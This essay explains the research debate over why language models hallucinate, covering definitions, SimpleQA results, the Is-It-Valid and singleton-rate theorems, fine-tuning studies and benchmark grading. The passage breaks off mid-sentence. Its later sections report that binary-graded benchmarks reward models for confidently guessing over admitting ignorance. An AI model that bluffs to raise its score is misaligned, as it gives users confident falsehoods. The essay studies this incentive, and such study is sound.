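# Why experts disagree about whether AI hallucinations can be stopped and whether their origins are understood

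## What a hallucination is and what experts dispute

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes states a falsehood as fluently and confidently as it states facts. Researchers call such a statement a hallucination. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by three researchers at the AI company OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, begins with an example. On 11 May 2025, the team used the DeepSeek app to ask the open-source model DeepSeek-V3 three times for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to give a day and month only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

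Each of those replies, read alone, looks like a fact the model had stored. A user who asked only once would get a definite date in the right format, with no sign that asking again would produce a different one. The question asked for a date only if the model knew it, so the model could have answered "I don't know." A full explanation must cover both where the false date comes from and why the model gives it instead of that answer.

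### Definitions

A plain-language companion to the paper, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements that language models generate. A few lines earlier, it describes them as cases where a model "confidently generates an answer that isn't true". Only the second description requires confidence. If DeepSeek-V3 had replied that the birthday might be 3 July but that it was far from sure, the answer would have been plausible and false, but not confident. Kalai's own usage also varies. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Horokh and Rizzo's (2026) notes on a lecture he gave at MIT, records a definition of hallucination as false information that a model outputs, with no condition on confidence.

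Definitions also vary across the rest of the field. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Only 24 first authors answered a survey, but 23 of them thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said their own work had done so. The programmer Simon Willison has endorsed the complaint that the word became "nearly worthless" once people applied it to every mistake, including an accurate summary of a web page that was itself wrong.

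The safest default is the broad sense of "hallucination", a plausible but false statement, and "confident error" is a clearer name for the narrow sense. Kim and colleagues would use "hallucination" only for confident errors, which they would sort by asking the question again in about ten different wordings that add no hints. If some wording gets the right answer, the model had the information and misapplied it, which they call a semantic illusion. (People make the same slip when they answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah.) If no wording gets either the right answer or an admission of doubt, the error is a confabulation, and the model probably lacks the fact or cannot retrieve it. The birthday error looks like a confabulation, but three repeats of one prompt are too few to classify it. The distinction matters because a better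 prompt can fix a semantic illusion, while fixing a confabulation probably requires outside information.

Hallucinations also differ in what they contradict. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the prompt. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although the word in the question contains only one. An extrinsic hallucination contradicts facts outside the prompt, as the birthdays did.

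These terms are older than chatbots and have shifted in meaning. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the idea to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, and then to automatic summarization, where an extrinsic hallucination was anything the source document could not confirm, even if it was true. Researchers in different fields can judge the same answer in opposite ways. Suppose a model is given a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, is asked where Holmes lives, and replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher may count this as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who tests general knowledge would count it as correct. Liu and colleagues therefore want every test to specify what it treats as true, how much of that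 the model can see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. Without those details, a report that some technique cuts hallucinations by 40% is very hard to interpret.

Much of the argument over causes and fixes concerns extrinsic errors by models that answer from what they learned in training, without using a search engine.

### Training, abstention and confidence

Developers build a chatbot in two stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text whose statements aren't labeled true or false. This produces a base model, which continues text well but doesn't reliably answer questions. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, often by rewarding answers that people prefer or that an automatic check finds correct. Some post-training produces a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering.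 An explanation of hallucination may apply to only one stage. For instance, the false birthdays could originate in pretraining, and developers could then fail to remove them in post-training.

A model that lacks a fact can abstain by replying "I don't know" or otherwise declining to answer. Its coverage is the share of questions it attempts. A model that declines every question never hallucinates but has zero coverage, so a hallucination figure means little without a coverage figure.

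To abstain at the right moments, a model needs a usable confidence signal, which can be judged on calibration and discrimination. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well the confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) shows that a model can be perfectly calibrated with no discrimination. If a model attaches 60% confidence to every answer and gets 60% of them right, its calibration is perfect, but its confidence is useless for finding the errors because every answer has the same score. Researchers usually express discrimination as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is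 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfect separation.

### How the measure changes the verdict

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure, such as which years the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. A grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI uses SimpleQA to compare two of its small reasoning models, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini. The first three rows below are OpenAI's published figures, and the last two are calculated from them by division.

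| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right, of all questions (accuracy) | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 26% | 75% |
| Right, of questions attempted | 46% | 24% |
| Wrong, of questions not answered correctly | 33% | 99% |

o4-mini scores two points higher on accuracy, the measure that most leaderboards use. But it attempted 99% of the questions, while GPT-5-thinking-mini attempted 48%, and on the questions each model attempted, GPT-5-thinking-mini was right nearly twice as often. The bottom row shows how often each model gave a wrong answer, rather than declining, on the questions it did not get right. o4-mini does much worse on this measure because it almost never declined.

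The phrase "hallucination rate" can refer to different rows of the table. OpenAI uses it for wrong answers as a share of all questions, which gives o4-mini a rate of 75%. The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses it for the measure in the bottom row, which gives the same model 99% on the same replies. Both definitions are legitimate, but both have limitations. A model that answered 99 questions out of 100 correctly and guessed wrongly on the last would have a rate of 1% under OpenAI's definition and 100% under Artificial Analysis's, because the bottom row does not reflect how much a model knows. A model can raise its accuracy on attempted questions by attempting only the easy ones. No row in the table separates hedged errors from errors stated flatly, so none measures confident error in the strict sense.

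The wording of the prompt matters as much as the choice of row. In their *Nature* paper *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison using GPT-5-mini, the developer name for the newer model. When the prompt did not mention scoring, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, while o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. The researchers then added an instruction that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess. GPT-5-mini stopped abstaining almost entirely. Its error rate rose to 76.7% and its accuracy to 21.8%, slightly but significantly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

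The instruction led GPT-5-mini to attempt an additional 62% or so of the question set, but its correct answers rose by only about 6% of the set. If its other answers stayed much the same, it got roughly one in eleven of the extra questions right, compared with more than two in five of those it answered without the instruction. So the model had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong, though its discrimination was far from perfect. Its low error rate therefore depended on declining questions, and one added instruction removed most of the benefit.

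### What "understood" and "stopped" can mean

Experts disagree about whether anyone understands hallucinations and, separately, whether anyone can stop them. Much of the apparent conflict comes from people using "understand" and "stop" in different senses.

Understanding hallucination can mean knowing the statistical pressure that produces it. OpenAI claims to understand it in this sense, and its companion post lists the idea that hallucinations are a "mysterious glitch" among common misconceptions. The claim rests on a mathematical argument, including a theorem on rare facts, that explains why a base model should get obscure birthdays wrong and spelling right. Kalai and colleagues point out that the argument does not depend on how any particular network works. It is therefore general, but it cannot trace what happened inside DeepSeek-V3 between the question and the answer "03-07".

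Someone who asks about the machinery wants that trace, showing which internal components supplied the date and why nothing in the model blocked it. An engineer may not care about the statistics or the machinery, and may consider hallucination understood only when a developer can predict a new model's hallucination rate before training it and then set that rate at will. It is possible to have one of these three kinds of knowledge without the others. The instruction in the *Nature* experiment changed GPT-5-mini's error rate by more than fifty points without anyone needing to look inside the model. A 2025 survey by Sun and colleagues, which Kalai and colleagues cite, names at least nine contributing factors, including randomness in word choice and early mistakes that lead to more mistakes. Such a list provides none of the three kinds of knowledge, and it does not show how much each factor contributes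 in a given model.

"Stopped" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a model makes no errors at all, and whether that is possible depends on whether the model may abstain. Kalai and colleagues observe that a program with a database of questions and answers, a calculator and the reply "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. They are right, though such a program would be of little use. Other researchers have proved that no computable model can learn every true answer. The two results are compatible because the first concerns a system that may decline to answer, while the second concerns one that would have to be right about everything. The two sides also share some of their mathematics. Yona and colleagues cite the 2024 version of the rare-facts theorem, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, as one reason to think hallucination is inevitable, while Kalai and colleagues hold that the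 theorem makes it inevitable only for base models.

A weaker goal is to eliminate only confident errors. Yona and colleagues favour this definition, which treats a wrong answer with an honest hedge as a hypothesis the user can check. One objection is that this only renames the problem, since a model could stop hallucinating in this sense and still be wrong just as often. The reply is that the hedge would at least warn the user. Yona and colleagues accept that some confident errors would remain.

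Most people who use these systems probably want one that makes few errors but still answers enough questions to be useful. No single threshold fits every use. Kalai and colleagues remark that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for an elevator, and an error rate that is tolerable for the first could be disastrous for the second.

Five positions have grown up around these questions:

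- Hallucinations originate in training data: Kalai and Vempala hold that a base model must produce some falsehoods because many facts appear only once in its training text, even if that text contains no errors.
- Grading keeps them alive: Kalai, Nachum and colleagues add that hallucinations survive post-training because most tests give a guess some chance of a point and "I don't know" none.
- Nobody yet understands them well enough: OpenAI's own system card for o3 and o4-mini, from April 2025, called for more research into why o3 made more false claims than its predecessor.
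- Nobody can ever eliminate them: Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla argue this from the limits of computation, in a 2025 paper entitled *LLMs will always hallucinate, and we need to live with this*.
- Stopping them costs correct answers: Yona and colleagues conjecture that models cannot separate their own truths from their errors well enough to suppress one without losing much of the other.

These five positions overlap. The same OpenAI researchers defend both the training-data and grading explanations. OpenAI itself called for more research into its models' false claims only five months before it announced that the statistical mechanisms were understood. Someone could accept that no model will be free of error and still think that better grading would remove most of the errors that matter. Experts disagree more sharply about the evidence on how well a model's internal signals indicate gaps in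 its knowledge, whether rewarding "I don't know" works outside a demonstration, and whether released models are getting better.

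## The case that hallucinations originate in training data

Some of a chatbot's falsehoods come from false text in its training data, but Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model would produce falsehoods even if every sentence in that data were true. They based this argument, made in September 2025, on a theorem about pretraining that covers any system that learns to imitate a large body of text, whatever its internal design.

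In their companion post, Kalai and colleagues compare the problem to labeling pet photos. Software can learn to tell cats from dogs from millions of photos labeled "cat" or "dog". But if each photo is labeled with the pet's birthday instead, no algorithm can work out the birthday of a new pet, because nothing in the photo indicates it. Base models rarely misspell words because spelling, like the difference between cats and dogs, follows patterns that recur everywhere. An obscure person's birthday, like the pet's, can't be worked out from such patterns.

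The analogy is not a proof, because a model could avoid ever stating a falsehood by always replying "I don't know" or by reciting only true documents from its training text. Either model would do badly at the pretraining task, which is to give every possible passage roughly the probability with which it occurs in the training distribution. A model that matched that distribution perfectly would also make no errors, but learning it would take an impossibly large amount of text. So the theorem has to concern models that have learned well from a finite sample.

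### The Is-It-Valid test

Kalai and colleagues relate writing to a simpler task, judging whether a finished statement is valid, which they call Is-It-Valid classification. They divide all the plausible statements in a domain into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, which contain |V| and |E| statements. The training text follows a probability distribution p, which gives errors zero probability. The base model is another distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to statements in E.

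Each item in the test depends on a coin toss. Heads produces a valid statement, drawn with the frequencies of the training text. Tails produces one of the errors, all equally likely. The classifier has to say which kind it has received. Any base model can act as the classifier without extra training: it accepts a statement if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and rejects it otherwise. The share of items that it misjudges is err_iiv. For every base model,

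err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The ratio |V|/|E| is small when there are many more wrong answers than valid ones. A question about someone's birthday, for example, has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the correct date and "I don't know." The symbol δ measures miscalibration, which is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total probability the training distribution gives them.

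In the proof, the classifier's mistakes above the threshold are errors that it accepts. Each has weight 1/(2|E|) in the test, because tails comes up half the time and there are |E| errors to choose from. But the model generates each with probability above 1/|E|, more than twice that weight. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.

Below the threshold, in the set of statements B, the classifier's mistakes are the valid statements it rejects. Their weight in the test is p(B)/2, and twice that is p(B). By the definition of δ, the model gives B a probability of at least p(B) − δ. Valid statements account for only a small part of this, at most |V|/|E|, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest, at least p(B) − |V|/|E| − δ, must fall on errors. Adding the parts above and below the threshold gives the bound.

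The factor of 2 comes from the coin toss. A classifier with no information misjudges half of the test, while a generator with no information can be wrong nearly all the time, so multiplying by 2 converts the classifier's error rate to the generator's scale. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, in an article that ScienceAlert republished, instead attributes the factor to mistakes accumulating over a series of word predictions. The proof doesn't depend on words or their order. It treats each statement as a whole, and would apply equally to a model that produced entire paragraphs at once. Early mistakes may well lead to later ones in practice, but that would be an additional source of error.

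The bound can be very close to a model's actual error rate. Suppose a model has no information about someone's birthday and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date, including the right one, and err_iiv is 1/2. No statement is above the threshold, so δ is zero. Only the true date is valid, so the bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

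Now suppose that the model always answers "I don't know", although its training text always gives a date. Its error rate is zero. But it gives all its probability to a reply that never appears in that text, so δ is 1 and the bound no longer rules out any error rate. A model can avoid errors on unlearnable facts this way, but only by departing from the text it was trained to imitate.

### Why pretraining makes δ small

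Pretraining penalizes such a departure. The standard training loss, called cross-entropy, is the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text, so a model lowers it by giving more probability to passages that actually occur. Kalai and colleagues consider a simple adjustment. Multiply the probability of every statement above the threshold by a factor s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they again sum to 1. If A is the set of statements above the threshold, the loss changes by

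−p(A)·log s + log(s·p̂(A) + 1 − p̂(A))

At s = 1, the slope of this expression is p̂(A) − p(A), and its size is δ. If δ is not zero, raising or lowering s slightly will reduce the loss, so training has not yet reached a minimum.

The argument depends on the network being flexible enough to make the adjustment and on training coming close to a local minimum. Both conditions seem easy for a large model to meet, since the adjustment involves a single number. Anyone with access to the model and its training text could check the result directly by comparing how often real and generated passages exceed the threshold. Kalai and colleagues offer less direct evidence. In OpenAI's tests on multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining but less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred outputs. Choosing among four letters is a much narrower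 task than writing, so these results support the argument but don't settle it.

### Rare facts and the unseen remainder

The bound becomes a prediction only when someone can estimate err_iiv. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, had already found a class of facts for which this is possible. They call these facts arbitrary because no rule connects them to anything else in the training text. Their example is a sentence about a woman named Alexa Wilkins eating a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. It is useful for a phone keyboard to predict "sandwich" after "tuna", but a model that generates whole sentences of this kind will nearly always be making them up.

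How often a model must do so depends on how many such facts its training text missed. Alan Turing devised a way to estimate how much a sample leaves out, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The method uses the share of the sample made up of items that appear exactly once as the probability that the next item will be new. This works because an example removed at random from the sample is absent from the rest only if it appeared once. If a fifth of the examples in a corpus appear only once, about a fifth of the next batch should be facts that the corpus does not contain.

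Kalai and Vempala's model had no prompts and no option to abstain. The 2025 theorem adds both. It assumes that every question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a set of possibilities and independently of every other answer. The training text sometimes gives that answer and sometimes gives "I don't know". The singleton rate, sr, is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training text, divided by the total number of training examples, N. For any training algorithm, with probability at least 99%,

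err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. The proof relies on a neat observation. Since the trained model cannot depend on answers it has never seen, one can imagine choosing those answers after training has finished. Whatever the classifier does with an unseen question, it then has an expected error of one half, which the factor 2 turns into a full unit. The total is the probability of meeting an unseen fact, which the singleton rate estimates.

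Suppose that 20% of the training examples are singletons, each person has 364 wrong birthdays, and there are 100 million examples. The term 2/|E| subtracts 0.55 percentage points, and the term for sampling luck, (35 + 110.5)/10,000, subtracts another 1.46. The error rate is then at least about 18%, less δ. Kalai and colleagues also describe an efficient, calibrated algorithm whose error rate in this case would be at most about 20.1%, so the floor could not be much higher. With a million examples the guaranteed floor falls to about 7.7%, and with ten thousand it disappears, because the proof has to allow for unlucky samples. The typical error rate would still be close to 20%.

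The algorithm behind the 20.1% figure also clears up two common misunderstandings. It memorizes every answer in its training text, including those that appear once, and errs only on questions whose answers it has never seen. Singletons are therefore a gauge of what is missing, and the theorem does not require a model to get the singletons themselves wrong. (Real models often do forget facts they have seen once, but that adds to the minimum.)

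The algorithm also outputs "I don't know" exactly as often as the training text does for each question. That frequency reflects what human writers did not know and is unrelated to what information the model lacks. Kalai and colleagues therefore argue that removing errors from the training text and adding abstentions would not eliminate most hallucinations.

The singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of people. The popular version of the result, that a base model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong if 20% of birthday facts appear once, is therefore slightly loose. If a corpus mentions the birthdays of 20 people once each and of 80 others ten times each, a fifth of the people are singletons, but only 20 of the 820 examples are, which is 2.4%. The error rate in the theorem also weights questions by how often they occur in the training text, so users who ask mostly about obscure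 people should expect worse results.

Kalai and Vempala's own analysis counts against treating the theorem as a general explanation. Books and articles usually appear many times in a corpus, because authors advertise them and indexes list them, so there is no statistical reason for a base model to invent references. Yet invented references are among the best-known hallucinations, and lawyers have been fined $5,000 for citing cases that did not exist. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited capacity as one possible cause, since a network has to store a great deal besides titles. The theorem also doesn't cover arithmetic, because rules determine the answers.

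### Other sources of error

The Is-It-Valid bound applies more broadly than the theorem on rare facts, because anything that makes valid statements hard to recognize raises err_iiv. Kalai and colleagues discuss several such causes, some of which are not really faults in the data.

A model may be unable to represent the pattern it needs. The trigram models of the 1980s and 1990s predicted each word from the previous two. Such a model uses only "out of" to predict the next word in both "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", so it cannot determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

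Kalai and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3's failure to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in the same category. The model receives the word in chunks such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K" rather than letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells the word out one letter at a time and reliably counts the Ds correctly. If the two models had similar training text, as Kalai and colleagues assume, the data cannot be the main problem.

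Some prompts differ from anything common in the training text. "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" looks like an ordinary question about which material is heavier, and some models may answer it as one. Other questions have answers that are too hard to compute. A securely encrypted message has one correct decryption, but no practical program can find it without the key. A model that imitates texts in which people give such answers will give wrong ones.

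False training text also causes errors, a problem Kalai and colleagues call "garbage in, garbage out". Kalai and Vempala distinguish false text that was never true, such as a popular misconception, from text that has gone out of date. Kalai and colleagues cite several demonstrations that models reproduce falsehoods from their training text, including work by Alber and colleagues (2025) on poisoned data in medical models. They do not analyze this cause formally, because the connection is obvious. False text does not weaken their theorem, since it normally adds to the errors that clean text would produce.

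False text and missing facts call for different remedies, however. Repeating a true but rare fact helps a model learn it, while repeating a misconception makes the model more likely to state it. Removing a false claim from the corpus prevents that particular error but doesn't supply missing facts, such as birthdays the corpus never mentioned. Post-training works fairly well against widespread misconceptions and conspiracy theories, perhaps because there are few enough of them for developers to target.

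### Experiments with controlled training sets

Nobody can easily vary the singleton rate of the whole web, so Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, built small training sets in which they controlled how often each fact appeared. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it, and trained each model on 10,000 film records from the IMDb database. Each record listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of singletons rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose roughly linearly from about 0% to about 50%.

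A slope of one half is compatible with the theorem, because the theorem subtracts miscalibration, which rose with the singleton rate. But it also means the singleton rate alone would have overestimated the errors by a factor of two. A bigram model can also splice two true records that share a name, so some of its mistakes come from its very short context.

Miao and Kearns then tested small neural language models, two versions each of T5 and GPT-2, which they trained further on 10,000 synthetic biographies. Singleton rates ranged from 15.5% to 99.8%. Models trained on data with fewer singletons again hallucinated less, and they learned faster.

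Miao and Kearns also changed the calibration of the smallest T5 model while holding the singleton rate at 27.65%. Near the end of training, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times. This made the model overconfident about the repeated examples, and its hallucination rate fell by roughly 40%. However, its accuracy on direct questions stopped improving, whereas under ordinary training it kept rising slowly.

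The effect varied across designs. Late repetition increased hallucinations in both GPT-2 models, whose architecture is closer to that of today's chatbots. Early repetition reduced them by only 8–10%, and repeating examples at both stages made no difference in any of the models. A lower bound cannot predict such details, because greater miscalibration allows a lower hallucination rate but does not guarantee it.

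These results support the direction of the relationship the theory predicts more strongly than its size. Miao and Kearns report that the exact relationship varied considerably with the model and the data, and they treat the theorem as a qualitative guide. They used old, small models and highly structured facts, and they changed the data at a late stage rather than throughout pretraining. The published article is also not entirely independent of the theory, since the journal lists Kalai and Vempala as its reviewers.

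### When fine-tuning adds new facts

After pretraining, developers often fine-tune a model on a smaller set of example questions and answers, some of which may contain information the model did not already have. Several researchers had suspected that training on new information teaches a model to assert things it does not know. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model.

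They took questions about people, places and works from the open database Wikidata and sorted them by whether the model could already answer them. They asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples, recording the model's top answer and 16 random samples each time. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was right, which was the case for 36% of the questions. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different proportions of unknown facts.

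The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped training at the point of best performance on separate questions, usually after five to ten passes through the data, the unknown facts had done almost no harm, because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had memorized everything, and its performance on other questions had dropped. A simple formula described the pattern well:

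accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of examples known and learned) − 8.3 × (share unknown and learned)

So learning an unknown fact did about as much damage as learning a known one did good.

Gekhman and colleagues also trained a version of the model only on unknown facts. Between the early stopping point and the end of training, its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.8% overall, and from 95.6% to 55.8% on test questions that the base model had reliably answered correctly. The theorem on rare facts cannot explain the second drop, since the model could recall those facts before fine-tuning. The cause still lies in training data, but here learning new facts interfered with the use of old ones. Stopping early or removing the unknown examples prevented most of the damage.

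Other studies have looked for the reason. Kang and colleagues (2024) found that when a fine-tuned model meets an unfamiliar question, its response imitates the answers paired with unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning examples. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes further evidence that, once a model learns a new answer, the words of that answer become more probable even in irrelevant contexts. It also notes that earlier experiments mixed several types of knowledge in one training set, which makes it hard to isolate the cause. Gekhman and colleagues tested one model, now several generations old, and counted every wrong answer as a hallucination. Their study is good evidence of a risk in fine-tuning, but it does not show how many of a current assistant's errors arise this way.

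### Which assumptions hold for real text

Some of the theorem's simplifications make its conclusion more cautious. In practice, training corpora contain errors, users ask questions that differ from those in the training text, and models forget. Each of these should push error rates above the theoretical minimum.

By contrast, the assumption that there is no pattern to exploit can make the singleton rate overstate the minimum hallucination rate. Kalai and Vempala's version requires every statement missing from the training text to be equally likely to be true. That is nearly right for birthdays but wrong for a person's native language, which a model can often guess from a name and a place of birth. Wherever such clues exist, some guesses about unseen facts will be correct, so the true minimum is lower.

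Like a hallucination, a scientific discovery is a statement that the training text does not contain, and under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions a model would have almost no chance of making a discovery. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) reach a different result by assuming a frontier of conjectures that existing evidence makes plausible but does not settle. If each conjecture has an even chance of being true, a model that explores the frontier will make, on average, one discovery for every hallucination there.

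They tested the idea by training models to propose chemical formulas with specified properties and changes to DNA sequences with specified effects. They took the correct answers from results published after the models' knowledge cutoff. Training sets with more singletons consistently led to more correct discoveries. Following the advice to reduce the share of singletons, by repeating examples or otherwise, might therefore make a model worse at science even if it prevents false biographies.

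Kalai and Vempala's result left open the possibility that a larger corpus would solve the problem, because under their weaker set of assumptions, the guarantee of hallucination shrinks as the corpus grows and eventually vanishes. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, removed that possibility. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it produces a statement outside its training text, and they prove that a model that innovates will, with high probability, also hallucinate, no matter how large the corpus is. Giving up calibration does not help unless the model also stops saying anything new. But their proof still assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. It also counts as false any statement that the source of the training text would never contain, so a model trained on Wikipedia would "hallucinate" whenever it produced a true statement that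 is absent from Wikipedia.

The 20% in the birthday example is an illustration, and real singleton rates remain uncertain. Kalai and Vempala note that many collections follow power laws, in which the share of items appearing once stays roughly constant as the collection grows. They also note that developers routinely delete duplicates, which should raise that share. Both points suggest that real singleton rates are substantial. Measuring one properly would require recognizing the same fact in different wordings across an enormous corpus, and the result would vary by type of fact.

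### Base models and finished assistants

Even an accurate singleton rate would predict errors only in a base model, because the theorem subtracts δ, which post-training can make large. Kalai and colleagues consider a large δ desirable, and write that a model that has learned not to hallucinate should be poorly calibrated in their sense. It should decline questions that the training text would have answered.

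Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, published in November 2026, quotes Vempala as saying that "hallucinations are inevitable because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset". His 2025 paper with Kalai limits that claim to base models. The two statements are consistent if the quotation refers only to models that remain calibrated to their training text, but a reader would be wrong to apply it to every chatbot.

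In the SimpleQA comparison, one added instruction more than tripled GPT-5-mini's error rate, although its training data stayed the same. The data can help explain why the model lacked so many of the answers and why obscure facts are harder than capital cities, but not why the same model gave a false answer under one instruction and abstained under another. Kalai and colleagues explain that difference by the way developers grade their models.

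## The case that grading rewards guessing

In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained or asked for context. These were finished assistants, and developers often use post-training to reduce this kind of error, so it is more surprising that they invented expansions for rare initials than it would be for a base model.

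Kalai and colleagues blame hallucinations on the tests used to judge language models. A student who doesn't know an answer will often bluff, because a blank earns nothing and a bluff might earn a mark. Outside school, people learn from embarrassment that bluffing can backfire. Developers judge language models mainly by exam-style tests, which don't teach that lesson.

### Why abstaining never pays

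Most of these tests use binary grading, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

Suppose a question has a finite list of plausible answers, and the model doesn't know which of them the grader will accept. The grader must accept at least one, so their chances of being accepted add up to at least 1, and at least one answer must have some chance of earning the point. That answer's expected score equals its chance of being accepted, so it is higher than the score for abstaining, which is always zero. Access to a search engine doesn't change this result, because guessing still has the higher expected score whenever the search finds nothing useful.

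The proof shows that guessing raises a model's expected score, but not by how much. A model with no relevant information would earn fewer than three points on average by guessing 1,000 birthdays, but about 250 by guessing on 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) makes a related distinction between multiple-choice tests, where random guessing beats abstention even if the model knows nothing, and open questions, where guessing helps only if the model has some information. So the incentive to guess is weakest when a model invents an answer with no information, as DeepSeek-V3 did with birthdays, and much stronger when it has a partial idea of the answer.

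### Ten benchmarks and what has changed since

To find out how common binary grading is, Kalai and colleagues examined four influential leaderboards in June 2025. Two of them, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combined eight existing tests between them. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, each rank models on a single test. In SWE-bench, models repair real software, while Humanity's Last Exam consists of 2,500 very hard academic questions.

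Nine of the ten tests used binary grading and gave no credit for "I don't know". They included multiple-choice exams such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two sets of mathematics problems, and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions. On SWE-bench, answering that no repair could be found gets the same score as submitting a broken one.

The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, a response that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets a 3 or 4, while a fair response with some issues, such as hallucinations, gets a 5 or 6. An "I don't know" could therefore score below a partly invented answer. Several of the other tests also use language models as graders, and these sometimes accept long answers that are wrong, which also rewards bluffing.

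Kalai and colleagues surveyed only ten tests, which they chose for their prominence. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of tests, some of which accept "I don't know". One test of social bias describes a Christian and a Muslim running from a bombing and asks who probably planted the bomb. The right answer is that nobody can tell. The survey supports the narrower claim that the scores developers compete on rarely reward a model for declining to answer.

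Humanity's Last Exam also reports calibration error, but Kalai and colleagues explain why this can't be used to measure hallucination. A model that attaches 0% confidence to every answer has perfect calibration if all its answers are wrong and the worst possible calibration if they are all right.

More than a year later, the older tests have changed little. *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, from September 2026, examines four dominant benchmarks and finds that none rewards abstention. Even SimpleQA, which records abstentions separately, can end up being scored as simply right or wrong. Google's 2025 announcement of Gemini 3 reported accuracy on it, which the test's designers did not intend.

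The clearest change has come from new tests. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions. The accompanying paper, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), cites Kalai and colleagues' argument as a reason to penalize wrong guesses more than abstentions. The test's net score, which runs from −100 to 100, rises with correct answers, falls with wrong ones and doesn't penalize refusals.

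Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its Intelligence Index, a widely quoted overall ranking. Version 4.0 of the index included it alongside GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, and Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists it as one of nine tests in version 5.0.1. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka reports that version 5.0 gives equal weight to four categories, so a single test can't account for more than a quarter of the total. Anthropic uses a similar net score in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. These are real changes, but they mostly add a new test to the old ones, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this isn't enough.

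### Confidence targets

Their alternative is to add a confidence target to existing questions. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake costs t/(1−t) points, a correct answer earns 1, and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so the best policy is to follow the instruction. For a model that is 60% sure of its answer, the choices are:

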